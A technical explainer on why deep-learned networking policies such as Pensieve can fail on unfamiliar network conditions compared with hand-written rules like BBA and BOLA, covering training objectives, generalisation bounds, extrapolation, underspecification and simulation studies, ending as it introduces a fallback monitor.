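# How deep networks and hand-written rules cope with unfamiliar inputs in networking and computer systems

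## Learned policies and hand-written rules in networks and computer systems

Computer networks and data centres depend on small decisions that software makes many times a minute, such as how fast to send data over a shared link or which picture quality a video player should fetch next. A policy is anything that turns observations into actions. For decades, engineers wrote rule-based policies for these decisions by hand, as formulas or if-then rules with a few adjustable thresholds. In a learned policy, a deep neural network determines the action. The neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training sets these numbers from data or simulated experience.

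Learned policies appeal partly because they save labour. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *NetLLM* that good rules take intensive human effort to devise, implement and validate, and that learned policies have often improved on them significantly. They add that a neural network can do worse than conventional rules under conditions unlike its training data.

### The decision in video streaming

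Much of the evidence on this drawback comes from video streaming. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates (amounts of data per second of video). A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. In adaptive bitrate streaming (ABR), the player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer and chooses a bitrate before each download. Spiteri, Urgaonkar and Sitaraman (2016) explain in *BOLA* that this choice is difficult because viewers want both high bitrates and playback that never freezes, and a bitrate above what the network can carry eventually freezes playback.

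Playback removes one second of video from the buffer every second. If the network delivers $C$ megabits per second (Mbps) and the player fetches video of bitrate $R$, the download adds $C/R$ seconds of video per second, so the buffer shrinks whenever $R$ exceeds $C$. Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014), in *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation*, show a Netflix session in which capacity fell from 5 Mbps to 0.35 Mbps while the player kept fetching 3 Mbps video. The download then added only about 0.12 seconds of video per second. The buffer emptied and the viewer waited 200 seconds, although the lowest available bitrate, 0.235 Mbps, was low enough for the slower link.

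Other decisions have the same shape, and later evidence draws on them:

- In congestion control, a sender adjusts its sending rate using signals such as the round-trip time (RTT), the time a packet and its acknowledgement take to go out and back.
- In server scaling, a cloud service decides how many servers to run as demand rises and falls.
- In query planning, a database chooses how to execute a query, relying heavily on a cardinality estimate, its guess at how many rows each step will return.
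- In traffic classification, software labels a flow of packets with the application that produced it, often when encryption hides the contents.

Traffic classification is a prediction problem, with a right answer for each flow. The other tasks are control problems, where each action changes the conditions for the next one.

### BBA, a rule with one input

The rule that recurs most often in this field is BBA, the buffer-based approach of Huang and colleagues. It ignores throughput and uses only $B$, the number of seconds of video in the buffer. Below a reserve of $r$ seconds the player fetches the lowest bitrate $R_{\min}$. Above an upper mark, $r + c$ seconds, it fetches the highest, $R_{\max}$. In between, the target rises in a straight line:

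$$f(B)=\begin{cases}R_{\min} & B\le r\\[4pt] R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\dfrac{B-r}{c} & r<B<r+c\\[4pt] R_{\max} & B\ge r+c\end{cases}$$

In their first test at Netflix, Huang and colleagues set the reserve at 90 seconds and the upper mark at 216, in a player whose buffer held 240. For a video with bitrates of 235, 375, 560, 750, 1050, 1750, 2350 and 3000 kilobits per second (kbps), and 150 seconds of video in the buffer, the target is $235 + 2765 \times 60/126$, or about 1552 kbps. No version has that bitrate, so the player keeps its current one until the target reaches the next one up or down. A player already at 1050 or 1750 kbps therefore stays there. The player steps up from 1050 to 1750 when the buffer reaches about 159 seconds and steps back down when it falls to about 127, which keeps it from switching rapidly between the two.

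The rule lowers the bitrate as the buffer empties. As long as the network can carry the lowest bitrate, and the reserve covers the time a chunk takes to arrive, the buffer starts growing again before it runs out. Compared with Netflix's default policy at the time, this first version cut stalls by 10–30% but lowered the average video bitrate by 100–175 kbps. Most of that drop came at the start of a session, when the buffer is nearly empty and its level gives no information about the network. A later version added a throughput estimate for that phase.

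### Scoring a stream

Comparing policies requires a single number that combines picture quality and freezes. The usual choice is a quality of experience (QoE) score. In its linear form, which Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as conventional, the score is

$$\text{QoE}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(R_n-\mu\,T_n\right)-\sum_{n=2}^{N}\left|R_n-R_{n-1}\right|$$

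Here $N$ is the number of chunks in the video, $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$ in Mbps, and $T_n$ is the number of seconds the video froze while chunk $n$ downloaded. The weight $\mu$ is the penalty for each second of freezing, and the last sum penalizes every change in quality.

With $\mu = 4.3$, a common value, four chunks at 1.2, 1.2, 2.85 and 2.85 Mbps score 8.1 points minus 1.65 for the change in bitrate, an average of 1.61 per chunk. If the step up causes a one-second freeze, the total drops by another 4.3 points and the average falls to 0.54. Staying at 1.2 Mbps throughout would average 1.2, so the step up is worthwhile only if a freeze is fairly unlikely.

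Researchers choose different weights in different papers. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, subtract 10 points per second of freezing instead of 4.3. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match, and a policy that outscores another under one set of weights can score below it under a different set.

### RobustMPC and Pensieve

Yin, Jindal and colleagues (2015) introduced RobustMPC, the strongest of the older rules, in *A Control-theoretic approach for dynamic adaptive video streaming over HTTP*. MPC stands for model predictive control, a standard engineering method that plans a few steps ahead and replans after each one. The controller first forecasts throughput as the harmonic mean of the last five download speeds, which gives more weight to low values. For four downloads at 2 Mbps and one at 8 Mbps, the harmonic mean is 2.35 Mbps, while the ordinary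 mean is 3.2 Mbps. The controller then lowers the forecast according to the largest forecast error over the past five chunks. It uses the lowered forecast to calculate the QoE of every possible sequence of bitrates for the next five chunks, which means 7,776 sequences if there are six bitrates. The player fetches the first chunk of the best sequence, and the controller repeats the calculation.

In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) replaced the forecast and the plan with a neural network. Their system, Pensieve, is the learned method usually used for comparison. The network takes in the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. It outputs a probability for each available bitrate.

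Mao and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in this case each chunk's contribution to QoE. The trials took place in a simulator that replays recordings of real networks. For every chunk, the simulator works out the download time from the recording, drains the buffer by that amount, adds the chunk's four seconds and counts a freeze if the buffer could not cover the wait. It gets through 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. After each batch of decisions, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$:

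$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The advantage $A$ measures how much better that action turned out than the network's average choice in the same situation, including the effect on later chunks. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. An extra term, which shrinks during training, keeps the network exploring different actions. Training took about four hours in total.

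The results made Pensieve the standard reference. Mao and colleagues reported average QoE 12–25% above the best existing policy, including 15.5% above RobustMPC on recordings of American broadband under the linear score. But the test recordings came from the same two collections as the training recordings. For the mobile collection, the two sets were probably very similar, since the paper describes cutting 1,000 windows of 320 seconds from 30 minutes of measurements and then splitting the corpus at random. The gain is therefore best treated as evidence of performance under familiar conditions. The paper also reported success on some unfamiliar networks, and later simulation studies tested that claim more rigorously.

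### What makes an input unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions from which a policy's training data came. Mao and colleagues limited Pensieve's to recordings with an average throughput below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps. A condition is out of distribution if it was absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Rotman and colleagues define the data as the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A policy's actions help determine what it observes, so a run of unusual actions can lead to a situation that training never covered, even on an ordinary network.

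The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is a value outside the training range. Xia and colleagues give the example of a congestion-control policy trained on links of up to 100 Mbps and then run on a 1,000 Mbps link. Such conditions can be easy to handle. On a very fast link, the right video quality is the highest, and BBA, a hand-written rule, reaches it as soon as the buffer fills. But the recordings used to train Pensieve, a learned policy, excluded such links because the choice was trivial.

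Familiar values can also arrive in an unfamiliar order or combination. Suppose the training recordings include long stretches at 1 Mbps and long stretches at 5 Mbps. If a link jumps between those speeds every few seconds, the sequence is new even though both values are familiar, so a check on the range of each input would miss it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) draw similar distinctions between interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that "generalisation" is underspecified on its own, since a method that helps with one sort of novelty may hurt with another.

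In other cases the system itself has changed, so the same action has a different effect. Pensieve's simulator assumes that each download uses all the recorded throughput. Real servers often run with a feature that makes a connection start slowly again after a pause, and small chunks then finish downloading before the connection is back to full speed. On an emulated 6 Mbps link, Mao and colleagues found that throughput depended on the requested bitrate when this feature was on, but was close to 6 Mbps at every bitrate when it was off. Rotman and colleagues note that routing changes, network failures and the arrival or departure of other traffic can also make operation differ from training.

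### Two ways to measure a failure

Researchers judge a policy under new conditions in two ways, and these can disagree. One is the policy's drop from its own earlier score. The other is its score against a rule under the same new conditions. Invented QoE figures per chunk show how far apart they can be:

| Conditions | Learned policy | Rule | Learned policy's drop | Learned policy's lead over the rule |
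|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar networks | 2.0 | 1.7 | – | +0.3 |
| Crowded mobile link | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Steady office link | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

On the mobile link, the learned policy's score drops by 40%, but it still beats the rule by as much as before because the link is hard for any policy. On the office link, its score barely drops, but it falls behind because only the rule takes advantage of the easier conditions. Kirk and colleagues warn that the drop can mislead because test conditions may be harder or easier than training conditions. They also note that a model no better than chance in both training and test conditions has a drop of zero. They advise reporting the drop only alongside the test score.

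The comparison with the rule matters more to an operator who already runs a rule that works. Xia and colleagues use a version of this comparison that they call the gap-to-baseline, the amount by which a learned policy falls behind a rule in one particular environment. In video streaming, congestion control and load balancing (assigning requests to servers), learned policies beat the rules on average but lost to them in a substantial fraction of environments. Those environments came from the same ranges as the training data, so a loss to a rule does not by itself prove that the input was unfamiliar. Showing that requires both comparisons, or at least a second learned policy trained on data from the new conditions.

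The comparison also depends on which rule the researchers pick and how well they tune it. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the planning controller without RobustMPC's cautious forecast could do worse than a naive rule that matches the bitrate to recent throughput. A learned policy that looks good next to RobustMPC would look excellent next to the untuned controller.

### What rules assume

Hand-written rules are also set for particular conditions, and BBA's thresholds are the clearest example. Netflix's player used a reserve of 90 seconds and an upper mark of 216 seconds, while Mao and colleagues ran the rule with 5 and 15. With 12 seconds in the buffer, the Netflix settings give the lowest bitrate, and the second pair gives a target 70% of the way from the lowest bitrate to the highest. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reset the reserve again for a research site whose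 buffer held at most 15 seconds. The Netflix thresholds would have kept every viewer there permanently at the lowest quality.

RobustMPC assumes that the last five downloads help predict the next five. On a synthetic network that averaged roughly 4.5 Mbps with large swings, Mao and colleagues found that its forecasts stayed around 2 Mbps, so the player chose lower bitrates than the network could support while its buffer kept growing. BOLA, the buffer-based rule of Spiteri and colleagues, has been proven near-optimal, but the proof assumes that bandwidth follows a random process whose statistics stay constant over time. The operator must also choose how to weigh quality against smooth playback.

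Hand-written rules can also be based on data. Huang and colleagues developed BBA through experiments on Netflix that each involved more than half a million real users, so its design arguably drew on more contact with real viewers than that of Pensieve, which was trained entirely in simulation. Some policies combine rules and learning. Yan and colleagues built Fugu, which keeps the planning step of model predictive control and replaces only the forecast with a neural network, trained on data from their own site. An unfamiliar network can make Fugu's forecast inaccurate, but the planning step still explicitly calculates the consequences of each bitrate.

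## Why good average performance does not protect against unfamiliar inputs

### What training optimizes

Training searches for network parameters that make an average loss small. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write this average, called the risk, as

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

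Here $P$ is the training distribution, $X$ is an input, $Y$ is its correct answer, $f$ is the function the network computes, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(X)$ when the correct answer is $Y$. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to compare with, so it maximizes total reward instead, but this too is averaged over whatever conditions the simulator generates.

Splitting the average shows what it leaves out. Take any set of conditions $A$ that has probability $p$ under $P$:

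$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid \text{not }A]+p\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid A]$$

If $p=0$, the second term vanishes. Two policies that behave identically outside $A$ then get the same score, whatever they do inside it.

If $p$ is small but positive, training may favour the policy that fails. Suppose a change to a video policy raises QoE by 0.01 points per chunk in 99.9% of conditions and lowers it by 5 points in the other 0.1%. The average rises by about 0.005, so training keeps the change. Testing on held-out data with the same mix of conditions doesn't reveal the problem, because the rare conditions have the same small weight in the test average.

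### What the guarantees cover

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives their usual form, which is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on a sample lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true risk. For one fixed network scored on fresh test data, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size needed as $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. About 4,600 test cases are therefore enough to estimate the risk to within 0.02 with 95% confidence.

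The guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the distribution that the deep network will meet in use. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across two different distributions, so the standard bound fails in that case. Control problems violate the independence requirement because later observations depend on earlier actions (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). An engineer can address this by treating each whole session as one test case, but the sessions must still come from the same mix of computer networks that the deep network will meet in use.

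Other bounds allow the distribution to change, at a price. For classifiers that answer yes or no, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The left side is the error of classifier $h$ under the new conditions $T$, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its error under the training conditions $S$. Any two classifiers that the method could produce may disagree more often on new inputs than on old ones, or less often, and $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on $S$ and $T$ that a single classifier can achieve. If the training error is 3%, the largest difference is 20 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 2%, the error under the new conditions is at most 25%.

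An operator can estimate $d$ from new inputs without knowing the correct answers, but estimating $\lambda$ requires some of those answers. The bound also becomes useless when the conditions differ a lot. If some pair of classifiers agrees on every old input and disagrees on every new one, $\tfrac12 d$ equals 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. Deep networks are flexible enough that such a pair probably exists whenever the old and new ranges do not overlap. (This doesn't imply that the network will fail, only that the theorem provides no assurance.)

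*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that, without labelled examples from the new conditions, no algorithm can in general guarantee success just because the new inputs resemble the training inputs. The existence of a classifier that works for both is not enough on its own either. In one of the paper's examples, training inputs and new inputs alternate along a line, arbitrarily close together. Every training input has the label 0 and every new input the label 1. A simple threshold classifier can barely distinguish the two sets, and no input has two labels, yet a classifier that is perfect in training is wrong on every new input. These are worst cases, and real networks are rarely so extreme. But any argument that a learned policy will cope with new conditions has to rest on more than the policy's test score.

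### Straight lines outside the training range

A network still produces an output when its input is unfamiliar, and theory describes the shape of that output for a common design, networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Once the network's input has moved far enough in one direction, moving it further no longer switches any unit on or off. The network's output is then a sum of straight lines, so it also follows a straight line.

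This happens sooner than one might expect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for a two-layer ReLU network $f$ and any direction $v$ away from the origin,

$$f(tv+hv)-f(tv)\to\beta_v h\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

The network's actual slope approaches the constant $\beta_v$, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes squared loss, an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99). The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

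Many quantities in computer systems follow curves. In a textbook model of a server that can handle 100 requests per second, with random arrivals at rate $r$, the average response time is $1/(100-r)$ seconds. Suppose a network learns this curve from loads of up to 80 requests per second and then continues along the slope it had at 80:

| Requests per second | True response time | Straight-line prediction |
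|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 88 ms |
| 99 | 1,000 ms | 98 ms |

A scaling policy that relied on this prediction would add servers too late, but a rule that used the formula would avoid this delay as long as the formula was right.

When a policy chooses among a few actions, straight-line extrapolation can make it more certain as the input gets less familiar. The policy network usually converts its final outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the outputs grow along lines of different slopes, the probability of one action approaches 1. That may be harmless. On an extremely fast link, for example, the policy should be nearly certain about choosing the highest bitrate. But the certainty comes from how the network extrapolates, so it isn't evidence that the choice is right.

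Xu and colleagues also found conditions under which extrapolation works. If the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction, the network learns it everywhere, given enough data. When they held one input constant throughout training, errors on new inputs were much larger. A simulator that uses the same round-trip time in every run also holds an input constant. Networks built from units other than ReLU were limited too, and extrapolated well only when their units resembled the function to be learned.

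### Equally good networks that disagree

Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as the random initial values of the parameters. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Chance partly determines which of these networks the engineer gets, and the differences between them may appear only under new conditions.

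Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow exponentially at rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta=0.15$ per day with $D=20$ days and $\beta=1.1$ per day with $D=1$ day both give growth of 0.1 per day and fit the early data equally well. Under the model's equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and 0.4% in the second. More early data would not help distinguish the two cases.

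Deep networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary inputs can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on ordinary images barely predicted its rank on corrupted ones. Underspecification, where training can produce many different networks that score equally well on ordinary test data, explains the spread between the networks but not the large drop they all share. The spread also varied with the type of corruption, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

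An engineer who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best test score hasn't necessarily chosen the one that copes best with unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and adds that a good score on one set of unfamiliar inputs may be accidental. Most of this evidence comes from images, text and medicine. In a networking study, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Amir, Maayan and colleagues trained congestion-control networks independently and treated disagreement between them on unfamiliar inputs as a warning sign. Their theory was that correct decisions tend to be alike while wrong ones differ.

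### Conditions too rare to appear in the data

Amir and colleagues list another reason for failure that applies even when the training distribution is right: a finite sample can miss its rare cases. If a condition has probability $p$ and the training set has $n$ independent samples, the chance that the condition never appears is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a condition affects one session in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 sessions. If a condition affects one session in 10,000, a 1,000-session training set has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, yet it occurs about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily sessions.

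The formula depends on the number of independent samples, which in networking datasets is often smaller than the dataset's size suggests. Pensieve's mobile recordings, for example, come from half an hour of measurements, which contains fewer than six non-overlapping 320-second windows. If the effective sample is five independent windows, a condition that affects one window in ten has a 59% chance of being absent from the sample.

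A single example in the training data is not enough for a deep network to learn to handle a rare condition. One session in 1,000 has only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss, so training does little to improve performance on it. Engineers who write rules can do better because they can add code for a link failure without ever having recorded one, though they can also forget to.

### Dynamics the simulator leaves out

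More simulated data can make rare events common, but only if the simulator reproduces them faithfully. *Learning Sub-Second Routing Optimization in Computer Networks requires Packet-Level Dynamics* (Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where it doesn't, in routing, which means choosing the path that packets take through a network. Simulators used to train routing policies often model traffic as a fluid, with a fixed volume entering the network and dividing among the links. Real traffic mostly uses TCP, a protocol whose senders speed up until they lose packets and then slow down. Changing the route therefore also changes how much traffic they send, which a fluid model omits.

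Earlier work reported that MAGNNETO, a learned policy trained in a fluid simulator, outperformed standard protocols in that simulator. In a simulator that tracks individual packets, it delivered 4.5% less data than EIGRP on random networks of 6 to 10 nodes with heavy TCP traffic. EIGRP is a standard protocol that computes shortest paths from link speeds and delays and ignores current traffic. M-Slim, a modified version of MAGNNETO trained at packet level, delivered 3.3% more than EIGRP.

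MAGNNETO's results also depended on the random seed, ranging from 53.1 to 63.2 megabytes per run under the same traffic, while M-Slim's stayed between 62.8 and 64.3. Underspecification would produce this spread if fluid training left packet-level behaviour to chance, but the study does not establish that the MAGNNETO seeds performed equally well in their own simulator.

M-Slim also sets all the link weights in one pass, whereas MAGNNETO adjusts them repeatedly, and it uses a simpler neural network. The change of simulator is therefore a plausible cause of the improvement, but these other differences could also have contributed. Both results come from simulation, and even a packet-level simulator differs from real equipment.

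### How one wrong decision leads to another

In a control problem, a mistake also changes the inputs that follow. In *Karma*, Xu, Chen and Ma (2023) compared policies for choosing video bitrate with an expert policy that plans with full knowledge of the recorded network. On an unfamiliar network, two learned policies, Pensieve and Comyco (which learned by imitating an expert), followed the expert until the sixth or seventh chunk, then chose a different bitrate and drifted further away. The researchers speculate that an unfamiliar observation triggered the first deviation, which then led to even less familiar states. They illustrate this with a single session.

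A simple calculation shows how much such a chain could matter. Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and every decision after the first error is also wrong. Over a video of 48 chunks, the expected number of bad decisions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{48}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 10.1$$

If errors did not spread, it would be 0.48. Real policies fall somewhere in between, since many wrong choices are easy to recover from.

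Reinforcement learning offers some protection against unfamiliar inputs. A policy that only imitates an expert may never encounter the consequences of its own mistakes during training. Pensieve trained on sessions shaped by its own decisions, so it had practice recovering from its mistakes, but only on networks like those in its training data.

### Why a rule can hold up

BBA, which sets the bitrate from the buffer level alone, shows how a simple rule can avoid several of these problems. Suppose that throughput in every training recording stayed above 1 Mbps, and that a viewer's connection now drops to 0.5 Mbps. The player uses Netflix's thresholds and bitrates and starts with a full buffer of 240 seconds. Ignoring the delay while each chunk finishes, BBA responds as follows:

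| Buffer level | Bitrate BBA fetches | Video added per second | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 to 186 s | 3000 kbps | 0.17 s | shrinks |
| 186 to 159 s | 2350 kbps | 0.21 s | shrinks |
| 159 to 127 s | 1750 kbps | 0.29 s | shrinks |
| 127 to 113 s | 1050 kbps | 0.48 s | shrinks |
| 113 to 105 s | 750 kbps | 0.67 s | shrinks |
| 105 to 96 s | 560 kbps | 0.89 s | shrinks slowly |
| from 96 s | 375 kbps | 1.33 s | grows |

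After about four and a half minutes, the player alternates between 375 and 560 kbps with roughly 100 seconds of video in reserve. Playback never freezes. The rule works here because the buffer level depends on the combined effect of past choices, so a bitrate that is too high lowers it whatever the cause. The level also always lies between 0 and 240 seconds, so even a network unlike any seen before gives the rule an input within its normal range.

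For a learned policy with the same buffer, fetching 750 kbps video under the training conditions always adds at least 1.33 seconds of video per second. Once playback is under way, going below 750 kbps lowers picture quality and prevents no freezes, so training discourages it. A policy that never goes lower would do well on every training network. On a 0.5 Mbps network, however, it adds only 0.67 seconds of video per second, which is less than playback uses, so the buffer eventually empties.

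This is not inevitable, because the network might have learned a general tendency to lower the bitrate as throughput or the buffer falls, and straight-line extrapolation might then give the right answer. But nothing in its training objective ensures that. BBA's formula makes it lower the bitrate as the buffer falls, and an engineer can check this before deployment.

### BOLA's guarantee

For BOLA, another buffer-based rule, Spiteri and colleagues proved how close to optimal it must come. Before each download the player picks the version $m$ that maximizes

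$$\frac{V(v_m+\gamma p)-Q}{S_m}$$

where $v_m$ is the value of that version to the viewer, $S_m$ its size in megabits, $p$ the length of a chunk in seconds and $Q$ the number of chunks in the buffer. The weight $\gamma$ sets the importance of avoiding freezes, and $V$ scales the rule to the buffer size. If the expression is negative for every version, the player waits. In their worked example, with 3-second chunks, $\gamma p=5$ and $V=0.93$, the rule selects 0.331 Mbps when the buffer holds 9 seconds, 1.427 Mbps at 15 seconds and 2.962 Mbps at 18 seconds.

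Let $\bar v$ be the average viewing value per second and $\bar s$ the share of time without freezes. The theorem is

$$\bar v+\gamma\bar s\;\ge\;v^*+\gamma s^*-\frac{p^2+\Psi}{2p^2V}$$

The starred terms are the best values that any method could achieve, and $\Psi$ is an upper limit on the average squared download time. The proof assumes that:

- bandwidth varies randomly but with statistics that stay constant over time;
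- its mean, its mean square and the mean of its inverse square are all finite;
- the video is extremely long;
- $V$ is small enough that the buffer never overflows.

BOLA's theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions, including networks nobody has measured, so the operator does not need to know the bandwidth statistics. The standard guarantee for a learned policy differs mainly in that it applies only to the distribution that supplied the policy's data.

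The guarantee can be weak, though. On a steady 3 Mbps link, the largest chunk in the example takes 6 seconds to download, so $\Psi=36$. With $V=0.93$, or a buffer of about 25 seconds, the theorem as stated allows a shortfall of 2.69. The highest possible score is 2.63, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. A 240-second buffer permits a $V$ of about 10, which reduces the allowed shortfall to 0.25.

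BOLA performed much better in tests than in the worst case. In simulation with one of the standard test networks, the basic version reached about 80% of the best achievable score. Versions with practical adjustments, which the theorem does not cover, reached 84–95% across all the networks tested.

### Where the argument weakens

The case for rules depends on assumptions that an unfamiliar network can also violate. If throughput falls to 0.15 Mbps, below Netflix's lowest bitrate of 0.235 Mbps, BBA's buffer empties and the video freezes, as it would under any policy. BOLA's theorem does not cover a network whose long-run statistics change. BOLA's basic rule also cannot change its choice while a chunk is downloading. In one simulated session, bandwidth dropped just as a 3 Mbps chunk began, the download took almost nine seconds, and the buffer ran out. Spiteri and colleagues added a way to abandon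 such downloads.

A feedback signal helps a system adapt only to the conditions that the signal measures. EIGRP recomputes its paths when a link fails but does not respond to congestion, so M-Slim could beat it under heavy traffic. In light mixed traffic, where there was little congestion to avoid, M-Slim delivered 2.4% less data than EIGRP.

Networks can also learn to correct themselves. Xu, Chen and Ma built a policy called Karma in response to the drift they observed. It takes as input the observations and actions from the last four chunks, along with an estimate of the best QoE still achievable. In their example session, Karma returned to the expert's choices after a deviation at the seventh chunk. It scored 19.2% above Pensieve, the next best policy, on a collection of recordings that none of the learned policies had trained on. Karma and Pensieve therefore both outscored RobustMPC and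 the buffer-based rule on networks new to them. The shift was mild, however. Average throughput in the new collection was 1.79 Mbps, compared with 1.30 and 1.56 in the two training collections, and the researchers filtered all three by the same throughput limits as Pensieve's original training data.

Some designs reduce the problem by leaving the difficult calculation to ordinary code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that neural networks extrapolate well when their structure already contains the task's nonlinear steps, leaving only roughly linear parts to learn. M-Slim is arguably an example, since its neural network sets a weight for each link and a conventional algorithm then finds the shortest paths. After training on two network layouts, it delivered 4.5% more data than EIGRP on networks of 101 to 250 nodes under heavy TCP traffic. FieldLines, a policy from the same study that picks each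 next hop directly, lost its advantage as networks grew. This fits the theory, but Boltres and colleagues instead suspect that FieldLines lost its advantage because it changes routes too rarely on large networks.

None of these mechanisms gives a failure rate. The rare-event formula needs the probability of the event, the shifted bound needs the distance between old and new conditions, and the drift calculation needs the chance of recovering from a mistake. Researchers have to measure these quantities on actual networks, or run the policies and count the failures.

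## Simulation tests of a learned policy on networks it was not trained for

In 2017, Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve, their learned video-streaming policy, outperformed existing schemes even on networks it was not trained on. Rotman and colleagues tested that claim more widely in 2020. They trained a separate version of Pensieve on each of six collections of network throughput data, tested each version on all six, and compared its performance with that of the buffer-based rule BBA. In 30 of the 36 resulting pairs, the training and test data came from different collections.

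### Six collections of throughput

Two of the collections are recordings, one from a 3G mobile network in Norway and one from a 4G network in Belgium. The other four are synthetic: a program drew every throughput value at random from a fixed distribution. If the values are in Mbps, as in Pensieve's own recordings, the distributions have these properties:

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of values below 0.3 Mbps |
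|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 1, scale 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Gamma, shape 2, scale 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1% |
| Logistic, mean 4, scale 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26% |

The last column matters because the buffer shrinks at network speeds below 0.3 Mbps, the test video's lowest bitrate, whatever the policy does. A gamma distribution with shape 1 is exponential, so the first and last rows have the same shape and differ only in scale, by a factor of two.

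Rotman and colleagues used 70% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. An emulator replayed the throughput between a video player and a server, with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds. The video was a 48-chunk clip repeated five times, about 16 minutes in all. The score was the usual linear QoE.

Pensieve beat BBA in all six matched pairs. For the mismatched pairs, the researchers plotted raw scores for two training sets, Belgium and the gamma distribution with shape 2. BBA scored higher than Pensieve in nine of these ten comparisons. In some of the ten, Pensieve also scored below a baseline that picks each bitrate uniformly at random.

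The mismatch is the likely cause of these losses, because on every test collection the version of Pensieve trained on similar data beat BBA.

### Putting 30 results on one scale

QoE can be positive or negative, and a good score on a slow network may be a poor one on a fast network. To compare all 30 mismatched pairs, Rotman and colleagues rescaled each score:

$$S=\frac{Q_{\text{policy}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{BBA}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

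A normalised score of 1 means a policy does as well as BBA, and 0 means it does as well as random choice. Suppose random choice scores −2 points per chunk, BBA scores 0.5 and Pensieve scores −1. Pensieve's normalised score is then $1/2.5=0.4$, which is worse than BBA but better than random choice. Across the 30 pairs, Pensieve's normalised score was typically below 1, and some scores were below 0.

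The scale exaggerates differences when BBA is barely better than random choice. If random choice earns 0.3, BBA 0.5 and Pensieve −0.7, Pensieve's normalised score is −5, although it trails BBA by only 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 in the first example. A few pairs like this can dominate the mean, so the median is a safer guide to the result in a typical pair.

### Switching to BBA when the policy seems unsure

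Rotman and colleagues added a monitor that hands control from Pensieve to BBA when it detects signs of unfamiliar conditions, rather than trying to make Pensieve itself more robust. They compared three signals for the monitor.

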